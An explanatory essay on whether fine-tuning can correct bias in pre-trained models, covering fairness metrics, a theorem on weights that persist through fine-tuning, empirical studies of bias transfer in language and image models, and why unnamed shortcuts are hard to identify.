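# Fine-tuning a pre-trained model for fairness: why a bias must be diagnosed before it can be corrected

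## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Fine-tuning means further training a machine-learning model that has already been trained. The first round, pre-training, sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and adjusts some or all of them on a new and usually smaller dataset. Engineers mostly do this to save effort. Training from scratch takes massive amounts of data and computing power, while a pre-trained model already captures general patterns and only needs adapting to a particular use, according to *What is Fine-Tuning?*, an explainer from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

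Researchers also fine-tune models to make them fairer. *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (Parraga, More and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, gives two conditions for this. The practitioner must already know which fairness problems the model has, and a sufficiently large and complex dataset must exist. Both conditions sound sensible, but the survey states them in two sentences and cites no evidence for either.

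### A model that screens job applications

A hiring tool built at Amazon illustrates most of the ideas involved. In 2014 a team there began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Five people familiar with the project gave this account anonymously to Reuters, whose story ran in Arab News as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Amazon declined to comment on the tool.

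A bias here is a systematic difference in a model's outputs tied to a group or to an irrelevant feature. Deciding whether a bias is unfair requires a further judgement. Parraga and colleagues mention a standard dataset in which men earn more than women but also work more hours a week on average, and they accept working hours as a legitimate explanation of the gap. A reader who wonders why the hours differ may not accept that explanation, and no calculation will settle the disagreement. Judgement is also needed to choose the sensitive attributes, which are characteristics such as gender, race or age by which people may be treated unfairly. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity and so may need protecting too, while ethnicity is relevant information in some medical diagnoses.

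In Amazon's models, the word "women's" was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably in use. Many papers call this a spurious correlation. If a company has hired mostly men, the absence of that word correlates with success in its records, though it has no bearing on whether a person can write software. The ability to write software is the core feature, the one the task is about, and it stays predictive when the mix of applicants changes. The résumé of an excellent engineer who captained the women's chess club is a counterexample, a training example in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer. Finding many such examples usually requires group labels, which record each example's sensitive attribute or shortcut value.

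Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but people on the project said the models might still discriminate in other ways. One of them said the technology favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The episode does not test fine-tuning, because the engineers edited the programs instead of fine-tuning them and because gender bias was only one of the project's problems (the models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs). It does illustrate the worry behind the survey's first condition, since the engineers could neutralise the terms they knew about but could not rule out other bias.

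*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a June 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California that Workday, whose screening software most large American companies use, must face class-action claims. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Measuring a difference between groups

Knowing that a model has a fairness problem means, in practice, having a number for it. Suppose a screening model reads 300 applications and either advances or rejects each one, with these (invented) results:

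| | Applicants | Qualified | Qualified and advanced | Unqualified and advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 72 | 24 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 24 | 6 |

Demographic parity holds when the model gives the positive answer equally often in every group. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for each group a, where Ŷ is the model's answer and A is the sensitive attribute. Here the model advances 96 of 200 men (48%) and 30 of 100 women (30%), so the demographic parity difference is 18 percentage points. The calculation doesn't depend on who is qualified, which is an advantage when nobody trusts the records of past merit. Otherwise it is a weakness, because a model that picked people at random within each group could satisfy demographic parity.

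The false-positive-rate difference compares groups using only people who should get a negative answer. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) defines a group's false-positive rate as P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0), where Y is the correct answer. The model wrongly advances 24 of the 120 unqualified men (20%) and 6 of the 60 unqualified women (10%), a difference of 10 percentage points. A false positive in hiring benefits the applicant, but in police face recognition it can lead to arrest for somebody else's crime. The paper cites findings that some algorithms produced false positives 10 or 100 times as often for Asian or Black people as for white people.

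Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group for which it is least accurate. The model gets 246 of 300 applications right, or 82%. It is right about 84% of the men and 78% of the women, so its worst-group accuracy across these two groups is 78%. Experimenters often group people by both sensitive attribute and correct answer. The model is right about 90% of qualified men, 80% of unqualified men and 90% of unqualified women, but only 60% of qualified women, because it rejects 16 of the 40. With these four groups, the same model's worst-group accuracy is 60%. A worst-group accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how the groups were defined.

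Satisfying one of these measures can mean failing another, as Parraga and colleagues show with a university that has 30 places. Group A has 70 applicants, of whom 40 are qualified, meaning they have the required grades. Group B, which is marginalised, has 30 applicants, of whom 12 are qualified. A model that admits 21 people from A and 9 from B takes 30% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. But if it admits only qualified applicants, it takes 53% of those in A and 75% of those in B. A second model admits 23 from A and 7 from B. It takes about 58% of the qualified applicants in each group, but 33% of all applicants in A and 23% in B. Fine-tuning the first model to close its gap among qualified applicants will therefore open a gap in demographic parity. The practitioner has to choose both a group and a measure to define the bias before correcting it.

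### What the survey says about fine-tuning

Parraga and colleagues reviewed 95 debiasing methods for neural networks that handle images, text or both, and sorted them by when they intervene. Distributional methods change the data before training, for example by resampling it until men and women appear equally often. One-step-training methods build fairness into the main training run, often through an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Two-step-training methods train an existing biased model further to correct its bias. Inferential methods intervene when the model is in use, by altering the prompt or shifting the model's internal representations of words or images, without changing its weights.

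The two-step group includes fine-tuning, distillation and fair modules. In distillation, engineers train a new "student" model to imitate the biased one while penalising its use of sensitive attributes. Fair modules are new layers attached to the old model, whose original weights can stay frozen. Fine-tuning retrains the model without changing its architecture. The survey's table of methods lists only five fine-tuning papers, four on language models and one on a model that handles both images and text, with none on images alone. This is little evidence for general statements about the technique, but those statements matter because the survey names fine-tuning and prompting as the most promising directions for foundation models, which are very large models adapted to many tasks. It argues that cleaning billions of training examples is expensive and that nobody can optimise a general model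 for every idea of fairness at once. Prompting is still possible when a company sells access to a model without releasing its weights.

The survey describes fine-tuning as a specialisation procedure. Pre-training teaches a model general concepts about a kind of data, such as how language works, and fine-tuning then makes it "shift focus to fair concepts". It cites some encouraging results, including an experiment by Gira and colleagues in which changing as little as 1% of the weights of the language model GPT-2 was enough to make it fairer. The dataset is the "driving factor" in fine-tuning, whereas a fair module relies on added layers to reduce bias. Without a "sufficiently large and complex" dataset, repair "may not be possible". The practitioner must also "be aware of fairness problems that are already present" in the model, which may call for "a more thorough investigation via empirical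 analyses".

The two conditions differ in strength. The paper says only that meeting the dataset condition "may not be possible", but it says flatly that fine-tuning "requires" awareness. It also allows, in a parenthesis, for a narrower awareness, which is knowing whether one specific bias of interest affects the model. This takes much less work than listing everything wrong with the model. An employer worried about gender bias could test for it, fine-tune against it and satisfy the condition without knowing anything about age bias.

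This wording comes from the 2022 preprint. The survey later appeared in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* under a new title, *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Parraga, Móre and colleagues, 2025). Because the text may also have changed, a citation of the passage should go to the preprint.

### Pre-trained on what?

The survey uses "pre-trained" in an unusual sense, to mean a model already trained on its final task rather than one trained on a large general dataset. In that sense, Amazon's screener was pre-trained once it could score résumés. The definition fits the idea of repairing a finished product, but it is hard to reconcile with the passage on fine-tuning, where pre-training gives a model general concepts and the example is language modelling.

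Savani and colleagues had described the same kind of repair less ambiguously two years earlier. They start with a model that has been trained on generic data and fine-tuned for a specific task. They then add a stage they call intra-processing, which uses a dataset to adjust the model's weights and reduce its bias.

Most later experiments skip the middle stage and begin with a general-purpose model. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), for example, reports fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on tables of data for a prediction task. When the researchers first applied established debiasing methods to the data, the demographic parity difference was about 40% smaller on average, for both models, than after ordinary fine-tuning. Under the survey's taxonomy, this work is distributional and would hardly count as fine-tuning for fairness, because the model learned its task and its fairness in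 one run, from data altered beforehand.

An employer can count a finished screener's decisions by group before changing any of its weights. A general-purpose model makes no hiring decisions until someone adapts or instructs it to, so some of the bias that matters may come from the adaptation, and some may come from the pre-trained model. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that spurious correlations and underrepresentation can both pass from a pre-trained model into the fine-tuned one, and that targeted changes to the fine-tuning dataset can counteract them. *Ask Your Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* offers the rule of thumb that starting from a pre-trained model can help with unfamiliar kinds of input, but not with biases in the fine-tuning data. These results bear on the survey's claim, but neither paper tests the repair of a finished model.

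### Three claims and two readings

The passage contains at least two claims that an experiment could upset, and a third that many readers will draw from it.

One idea behind the claim is that correcting a bias requires awareness of it. Some methods have this requirement built in. Savani and colleagues designed their algorithms to maximise a performance score ρ while keeping a bias measure μ below a limit ε; a model that breaks the limit scores zero. Running these algorithms requires specifying μ and supplying the sensitive attribute. But someone who continues training on a more varied dataset does not specify μ, and whether that kind of fine-tuning can remove a bias is an open question until someone tests it.

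An engineer also has to know fairly exactly what the bias is. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen language models more than 24,000 pairs of job applicants who were identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. An engineer who assumed that one of those nine had the same bias as GPT-3.5-turbo, and fine-tuned it to favour Black applicants, would have widened the gap.

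It also matters which output is measured. Gao and colleagues found that ten of twelve newer models favoured women for callbacks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, each in two recruiter roles, for salary estimates on matched résumés. The male version received the higher estimate in all ten combinations, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The two studies used different résumés and only partly similar models. The male versions also had more assertive wording ("technical lead" against "people manager"), and where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it made up only about a third to three fifths of the gap. The studies therefore do not strictly contradict each other, but they make it doubtful that "the model is biased against women" is a precise enough diagnosis to fine-tune on.

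The claim about the dataset is imprecise. The survey gives no figure for "large" and no definition of "complex", and the word "sufficiently" makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because any dataset that fails can be called insufficient. A fair test has to vary size and variety separately to see which of them changes the bias.

The third claim is that a practitioner can use an audit, a planned measurement of how a model's outputs differ between groups, to determine whether fine-tuning is feasible. The survey says only that becoming aware of a problem may take empirical analysis. It does not say that the same analysis can predict whether more training will remove the bias. A gap of 18 points might close with a few hundred well-chosen examples or persist after a hundred thousand, and the size of the gap does not show which will happen.

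The evidence needed to refute the awareness condition depends on how one reads it. On the strong reading, fine-tuning cannot correct a bias that nobody knows about. One good counterexample would refute this, such as a model fine-tuned for another purpose in which researchers later found that an unsuspected bias had shrunk. Methods that work without group labels are often not counterexamples. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* covers research on cases where sensitive attributes are noisy, incomplete or hidden for privacy reasons. In such a case, an employer may know that gender bias is the concern but lack a record of each applicant's gender.

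On the weak reading, a practitioner cannot deliberately correct an unknown bias or confirm that it has been corrected. The claim about confirmation is nearly a truism, since showing that a gap has closed requires measuring it. The claim about deliberate correction is more substantive. Someone might succeed in weakening whatever shortcuts a model relies on without identifying any of them. But they would have intended only to remove shortcuts in general, and would still have to look at women's applications to learn whether the word "women's" was one of them.

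## What fine-tuning changes in a pre-trained model and what it leaves in place

How training changes a model's weights determines whether a bias can disappear without anyone identifying it. The answer can be derived exactly for the simplest models, but it is only an approximation for deep networks, and experiments are needed to measure how good that approximation is.

### One step of gradient descent

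Suppose a logistic regression model scores job applicants on two features. Skill is +1 for an applicant above the average and −1 for one below it. A dialect marker is 1 if the application contains a phrase typical of a certain dialect, and 0 otherwise. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability of advancing the applicant, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In this invented example, pre-training has left a weight of 0.5 on skill and −2 on the marker. A skilled applicant without the marker has a total of 0.5 and a 62% chance of advancing. With the marker, the same applicant has a total of −1.5 and an 18% chance.

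Gradient descent, the standard way to train such a model, takes an example, compares the model's probability p with the right answer y (1 for advance, 0 for reject), and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In logistic regression, the step for one example is

change in weights = η (y − p) x

where x is the list of the example's features and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Both η and the error y − p are single numbers, so the step is always a multiple of x. With η = 1, training on a skilled, suitable applicant without the marker, x = (1, 0), moves the weights from (0.5, −2) to (0.88, −2). The marker's weight stays put because its share of the step is the error times zero. If the same applicant has the marker, x = (1, 1), the error is larger and the weights move to (1.32, −1.18).

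The changes made over thousands of fine-tuning steps add up to some combination of the fine-tuning examples, so they can never move the weights in a direction at right angles to all of those examples. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to explain how a bias in a pre-trained model could survive fine-tuning on data that contain no trace of it.

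### The theorem

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, the source of the rule of thumb about pre-training mentioned earlier, turned the observation into a precise result, their Theorem 4.1. In slightly simplified notation it reads

ŵ = w_ref + w_⊥

Here ŵ stands for the weights at the end of fine-tuning. The term w_ref depends only on the fine-tuning data and lies in the space those data span, which is the set of all linear combinations of the examples. The term w_⊥ is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to that space.

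The proof has three steps. First, every update is a combination of fine-tuning examples, and w_⊥ is orthogonal to all of them, so w_⊥ never changes. Second, because of the same orthogonality, w_⊥ doesn't affect the model's predictions on those examples. Third, within the space the examples span, the loss is convex with a single minimum, so gradient descent converges to the same point wherever it starts.

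The result holds for logistic regression under some conditions. The examples must span fewer dimensions than there are features, since otherwise w_⊥ is zero. The learning rate must be suitable, and the loss must have a minimum. It has none if some set of weights separates the classes perfectly, because scaling those weights up always lowers the loss further. The theorem also applies to training that runs until it converges. In the proof, the bound on the squared distance to the final weights shrinks only in proportion to 1/(t − 1) after t steps, so a short run may leave part of an old weight in place even where longer training would remove it. The theorem doesn't cover weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would therefore slowly shrink w_⊥ too.

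### The same model on different data

Now fine-tune the screening model on applications in which 80% of the skilled and 20% of the unskilled deserve to advance. The weight on skill settles at 1.39, the logarithm of the 4-to-1 odds. What happens to the marker depends on the data:

| Fine-tuning data | Marker weight, starting from −2 | Marker weight, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No applicant has the marker | −2 | 0 |
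| Half have it, and it is unrelated to skill or to the right answer | about 0 | about 0 |
| Half have it, and past recruiters halved their odds of advancing | about −0.69 | about −0.69 |

If the marker never appears in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning leaves the model's penalty for it unchanged. The fine-tuned model is as accurate as it can be on applications like those it was fine-tuned on, but it gives a skilled applicant an 80% chance without the marker and a 35% chance with it. Testing the model on applications that also lack the marker will not reveal this difference.

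If the marker varies independently, its weight goes to zero, apart from sampling error. In the bottom row, the same prejudiced records improve a model that started at −2 and worsen one that started at 0, because the starting point doesn't affect the result within the space the data span.

A feature also has to vary in the fine-tuning data for its weight to be fully corrected. Most models include an intercept, a constant added to every total. Suppose the marker starts at −2 and the intercept at 0, and the employer tries to help dialect speakers by fine-tuning only on their applications. The marker and the intercept occur together in every example, so each step changes both by the same amount. When the marker reaches −1 and the intercept reaches +1, they cancel out and training stops. Dialect speakers now get fair scores, but everyone else receives a bonus of 1. Half of the original penalty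 remains, and an employer who tested the model only on dialect speakers would miss it.

### Exposure and awareness

The theorem does not depend on what the engineer knows. To remove the −2, the fine-tuning data must expose the bias, meaning that the marker is present in some examples, absent in others, and does not predict the answer. An employer could supply such data without ever having thought about dialect, for example by adding fairly judged applications from more regions, and the bias would shrink by accident. For logistic regression, this refutes the strong reading of the survey's awareness condition, that fine-tuning cannot correct a bias nobody knows about.

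An engineer who knows about the −2 but has only marker-free applications cannot change it by fine-tuning, however long the training runs. Knowing about it does help the engineer look for the right data, and a small amount can be enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got good results in one experiment with 64 de-biased images.

Broad data is not a reliable substitute for diagnosis, because it can just as easily resemble the bottom row of the table. A larger set of past hiring decisions, for example, would expose the model to more dialect speakers but also to more of the recruiters' prejudice against them.

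### What deep networks do differently

In a deep network, the layers between input and output build internal features from the raw input, and fine-tuning can change those layers too. A dialect phrase shares these features with many other words instead of having its own weight, so training on texts without the phrase may still change how the model treats it, for better or worse. The loss also has many low points instead of one, so the starting weights can affect the outcome even on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data.

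Cohen-Wang and colleagues offered the theorem as a source of intuition, which they tested on image classifiers. In one kind of test, they linked a colour tint to the right answer in the fine-tuning images and broke that link in the test images, or changed how often each class appeared, but added nothing new to the test images. In the other kind, they added unseen tints or turned the test images upside down. They compared pre-trained models with models trained from scratch, allowing for differences in accuracy on ordinary images. Pre-training gave a substantial advantage when the test images had new tints or were upside down, but almost none in the first kind of test.

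So where the fine-tuning data covered the inputs, the starting point also made little difference in deep networks. But the experiment measured whether pre-training protects a model from a bias in the fine-tuning data, not whether fine-tuning removes a bias the model already has. Researchers had been testing the latter since at least 2020.

### Early experiments on inheritance

Hate-speech detectors built on language models like RoBERTa tended to flag harmless sentences that mentioned groups, such as "I am a Muslim". In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on half of a collection of posts from the social network Gab while penalising it for relying on group words. They then discarded the final layer and fine-tuned the rest on the other half with no fairness measure.

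| Training | False-positive gap on Gab posts | False-positive gap on template sentences | Harmless news sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no mitigation | 35.6 | 21.5 | 69% |
| Two rounds, no mitigation | 37.4 | 17.7 | 75% |
| Two rounds, mitigation in the first only | 34.3 | 10.0 | 81% |
| One round, with mitigation | 18.7 | 4.8 | 84% |

On template sentences, which the researchers made by inserting group words into fixed patterns, the earlier mitigation cut the gap (lower is better) from 17.7 to 10.0, and the benefit lasted through the second round. On Gab posts it cut the gap only from 37.4 to 34.3, which is about the size of the variation between runs. This would be expected if the second round of training overwrites the model's earlier behavior on inputs like the second-round data and leaves more of it in place on other inputs. Mitigation in the final round still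 worked best. Jin and colleagues also found that the benefit carried over to new datasets and tasks, although results were less stable when they tried to reduce several biases at once.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about correcting a model before fine-tuning it. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, both to guess a person's occupation from an online biography and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model's word representations, removed gender associations from them with a debiasing algorithm, or replaced the whole model with an untrained one. These changes had little effect on the biases after fine-tuning. The model remained 1.3 times as likely to correctly identify surgeons from he/him biographies as from she/her biographies, however strongly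 the researchers applied the debiasing algorithm.

A regression linked the bias mainly to the fine-tuning data. When the share of she/her biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of correct identifications (she/her to he/him) was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pre-trained model's association between pronouns and occupations went with a change of only 0.5%. But when Steed and colleagues resampled the biographies to balance them, the pattern of bias across occupations barely changed (the correlation before and after was 0.94). They suggest that the share of women is a proxy for something subtler, such as the way biographies describe them, which resampling doesn't change. The fine-tuning data may well explain most of the disparity, but the regression did not identify a part of the data that an engineer could change to remove it.

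Pre-training mattered most for inputs that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. After the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term and fine-tuned again, the pre-trained model still classified a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic, presumably because the word had appeared as an insult in the web text used for pre-training. Fine-tuning left this association in place in a network with over a hundred million weights, just as it left the dialect marker's weight of −2 unchanged. In models without pre-training, the same deletion left a pattern of bias unrelated to the original one.

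Salman and colleagues found the same persistence in images. They planted a bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and training a network on the result. They then fine-tuned the network on other image collections that contained no yellow squares. Adding the square to a test image still made the network misclassify it more often than a network with a clean history. The effect was strong when they retrained only the last layer and weaker when they retrained everything. (Most other network designs they tried resisted better than their main one when they retrained every layer.)

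A bias can also persist through fine-tuning when nobody planted it deliberately. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and a network trained on it associates yellow circles with that class. In one experiment, such a network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis ball class. Adding a yellow circle to the pictures still skewed its predictions towards particular classes, but did not affect a network trained only on CIFAR-10. Someone inspecting only CIFAR-10 would have had no reason to look for this bias.

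### Why the early results differ

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether the fine-tuning data contained the relevant feature. Online biographies contain a lot of gendered language even without pronouns, so they gave RoBERTa plenty of evidence, much of it biased, to overwrite what it had learned before. By contrast, Salman and colleagues' clean images contained no yellow squares, and the scrubbed Wikipedia comments contained no identity terms.

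Whether fine-tuning removes a bias also depends on which layers stay frozen. When Salman and colleagues scattered yellow squares at random over the fine-tuning images, so that the square predicted nothing, retraining the whole network removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. The last layer can only reweight the features that the frozen layers supply. If one of those features mixes the square with something useful, the last layer cannot drop the square and keep the useful part.

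Differences in the kind of correction and the kind of task probably explain the rest. Steed and colleagues' debiasing algorithm subtracted gender associations from the model's representations of text, without reference to any task. Jin and colleagues trained the model to perform a task without relying on group words, then gave it the same task or a related one. Steed and colleagues regarded the two sets of results as compatible, since both show that fine-tuning can overwrite biases in the original model.

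Fine-tuning a deep network on data that expose a bias makes a correction more likely but does not guarantee one. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on pictures in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 new faces with equal numbers of old men, young men, old women and young women, which exposed the bias completely. Even with every layer free to change, the fine-tuned network was more sensitive to gender than a network trained on balanced data from the start. Perhaps 20 passes through the data were too few, or perhaps gender is harder to unlearn than a yellow square because it affects much of a face.

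### Evidence from newer models

RoBERTa and the image networks of 2022 are small by current standards. Developers of today's language models follow pre-training with post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families before and after post-training. The researchers located stereotyped preferences by disrupting the model's processing of a sentence's subject, then restoring parts of its internal activity to see which ones brought the preference back. The locations were largely the same before and after post-training. Copying activity between the two versions of a model, in either direction, had about the same effect as copying it within one version. The strength of the preferences changed only modestly, by amounts that varied with the model and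 the type of bias.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. The researchers swapped the instruction datasets of two model families, OLMo and T5, and measured 30 biases. Models that shared pre-training had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also tested whether bias persists through fine-tuning. The researchers developed a set of weights that reduced bias in the base versions of Llama and Mistral, then loaded it into the instruction-tuned versions. The weights reduced bias there too, with little loss of language ability, so instruction tuning must have left much of the biased structure in place. The paper concludes that ordinary fine-tuning "cannot" modify such biases, which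 goes too far. Developers assemble instruction data to teach useful answers, so it may contain few examples that contradict a stereotype. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if it contained many.

Unlike fine-tuning, prompting changes none of a model's weights. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), researchers at Apple found that models' gender biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 on a test of identifying whom a pronoun refers to. None of the prompt-based remedies they tried consistently reduced this transfer of bias from the original model.

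Results differ for models that combine images and text. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, chosen for similar accuracy and different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model and trained the combination to describe pictures and answer questions about them. If bias is inherited, the more biased versions of CLIP should produce more biased systems, but none of the 28 correlation tests across different measures, tasks and attributes was statistically significant.

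This is compatible with the point about frozen layers, even though CLIP was frozen throughout, because a small connector between CLIP and the language model could still learn. The language model was also frozen. Ramos and colleagues argue that the connector pulled the representations from every version of CLIP towards a form the shared language model could use. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the systems' representations of images rose from 0.940 to 0.994. This agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's 2023 finding that image models converge on similar levels of bias with enough fine-tuning data. But the test is weak because it covers only ten models. With that few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest here was 0.61. The study also doesn't show that the finished systems were fair. They may all have ended up with much the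 same bias, some of it from the language model.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Retraining all the weights of a large model is expensive, so engineers often avoid it. The most popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

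*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) reports that low-rank fine-tuning can preserve a model's old biases. When researchers fine-tuned models to make them less toxic, those with lower ranks tended to keep the original model's toxicity. In classification tasks, lower ranks also widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups. The paper attributes both effects to low-rank models picking up less information from the fine-tuning data.

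Other researchers did not find a general problem with LoRA. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared it with full fine-tuning on two image models and two language models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They found some cases in which LoRA made a bias worse, but in many others it was as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. *FairLoRA* (2024) likewise reports no systematic harm in image models, even at the lowest rank tested. The findings on group accuracy conflict with these results, but the findings on toxicity are compatible with them, because removing an established behaviour means moving the model away from its starting point, whereas learning an ordinary task may not. An engineer who uses LoRA to correct a bias would be wise to try more than one rank and measure the bias each time.

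### Bias that fine-tuning adds

A fair model can also become unfair, as in the right-hand column of the table of marker weights, where prejudiced records change a weight from 0 to −0.69. Steed and colleagues found this in their untrained networks, which began with no learned associations for any word. Training on a small number of comments mentioning a term like "gay" gave them the same biases as the pre-trained model.

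In *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, Zhang and Zhou (2024) trained two networks to predict income from census records, one in the normal way and one with a demographic parity constraint to make it fair. They then fine-tuned the final layer of each on further records without the constraint. A plot of the networks' internal representations after fine-tuning showed different patterns for men and women, clearly in the ordinary network and more faintly in the fair one. Zhang and Zhou conclude that fine-tuning can introduce bias whether or not the original model was fair. The plot supports this only weakly, because it shows the networks only after fine-tuning, and some of the separation may have existed before.

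Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, analysed the problem for the common case in which one company supplies a base model and another fine-tunes it. In their theory, the second company retrains only the final layer, whose weights have overall size ‖r‖. They prove that

(ε_v / ε_p) · C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v · C₆

Here ε_p and ε_v measure how much the outputs of the base model and the fine-tuned model depend on a sensitive attribute. η_v measures how much the fine-tuned model depends on a second attribute that the second company cares about, and C₅ and C₆ are constants for a given pair of models. Nothing forces ε_v to stay small, so fine-tuning can undo the base model's fairness. But undoing it raises the lower limit on the size of the weights, and reducing η_v lowers the upper limit. The second company may therefore be unable to reverse the supplier's choice and also meet its own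 fairness target.

Hopkins and colleagues tested this effect by training more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds, with the picture's background as the sensitive attribute. The more strongly they enforced fairness in the base model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost for a given level of fairness. The supplier's fairness rule affected this trade-off more than the rule applied during fine-tuning. They also retrained only the final layer, which could not recover information about the birds that the earlier layers had discarded. Retraining the whole network might have weakened the supplier's influence, as it did in Salman and colleagues' experiment with yellow squares.

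## Why a bias that nobody has named is hard to correct

The dialect marker in the previous section lost its weight once the fine-tuning data exposed it, whether or not anyone had noticed it. An engineer who wants to correct an unknown bias cannot count on the data happening to expose it, and so has to work out which of the model's features are shortcuts. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that the training data alone is not enough to identify them.

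### One dataset, two explanations

Suppose an employer has records of 1,600 past hires, half of whom did well in the job. Each record shows whether the person passed a test and whether they wrote their application in confident language. A feature matches the outcome if it is present in someone who did well or absent in someone who did badly. The hires joined two offices of equal size, but nobody recorded which office each person joined. The hiring story is invented, but the probabilities come from Lin and colleagues' example.

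| | Probability | All hires | A: office 1 | A: office 2 | B: office 1 | B: office 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and wording both match | 0.6375 | 1,020 | 480 | 540 | 544 | 476 |
| Only the test matches | 0.1125 | 180 | 120 | 60 | 96 | 84 |
| Only the wording matches | 0.2125 | 340 | 160 | 180 | 136 | 204 |
| Neither matches | 0.0375 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 24 | 36 |

In explanation A, the job is programming. The test measures an ability that affects how well people do, and it matches the outcome for 75% of hires in both offices. Confident wording is only correlated with success, and it matches the outcome for 80% of hires in one office and 90% in the other. The test is the core feature and the wording is the shortcut. In explanation B, the job is sales, so wording is the core feature and the test is the shortcut. Wording matches the outcome for 85% of hires in both offices, while the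 test matches it for 80% in one and 70% in the other.

Both explanations produce the same totals, and the employer has only the totals. When the two features disagree, the wording predicts correctly in 340 of 520 cases, so a model trained on these records will rely on the wording. That is the right choice under B, but under A the model will fail in a third office where the confident writers are the weak programmers.

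The theorem generalises this example. For any data of this kind, another causal model produces exactly the same distribution but has different core features. More records of the same kind would not help, because 1.6 million of them would show the same proportions. Recording each person's office would help, because the employer could then look for the feature that matches equally often in both offices. It would also help to know whether the job is programming or sales, which is obvious to the employer but missing from the records.

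Lin and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits in two colours. In one dataset, the digit's shape was the core feature and its colour was the shortcut. In the other, they swapped the roles. The shortcut matched the right answer in only 10% of the test images.

| Training method | Accuracy when shape is the core feature | Accuracy when colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
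| Learning from Failure (LfF) | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (EIIL) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), with the environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

IRM looks for features whose relation to the answer stays the same across environments, such as the two offices, so it needs each example labelled with its environment. EIIL instead infers the environments from the behaviour of a first, biased model, and it assumes that whatever feature that model relies on is the shortcut. This assumption was correct in the first column, so those results alone could suggest that EIIL discovered the shortcut without help. In the second column, the first model relied on the core feature, and EIIL discarded it.

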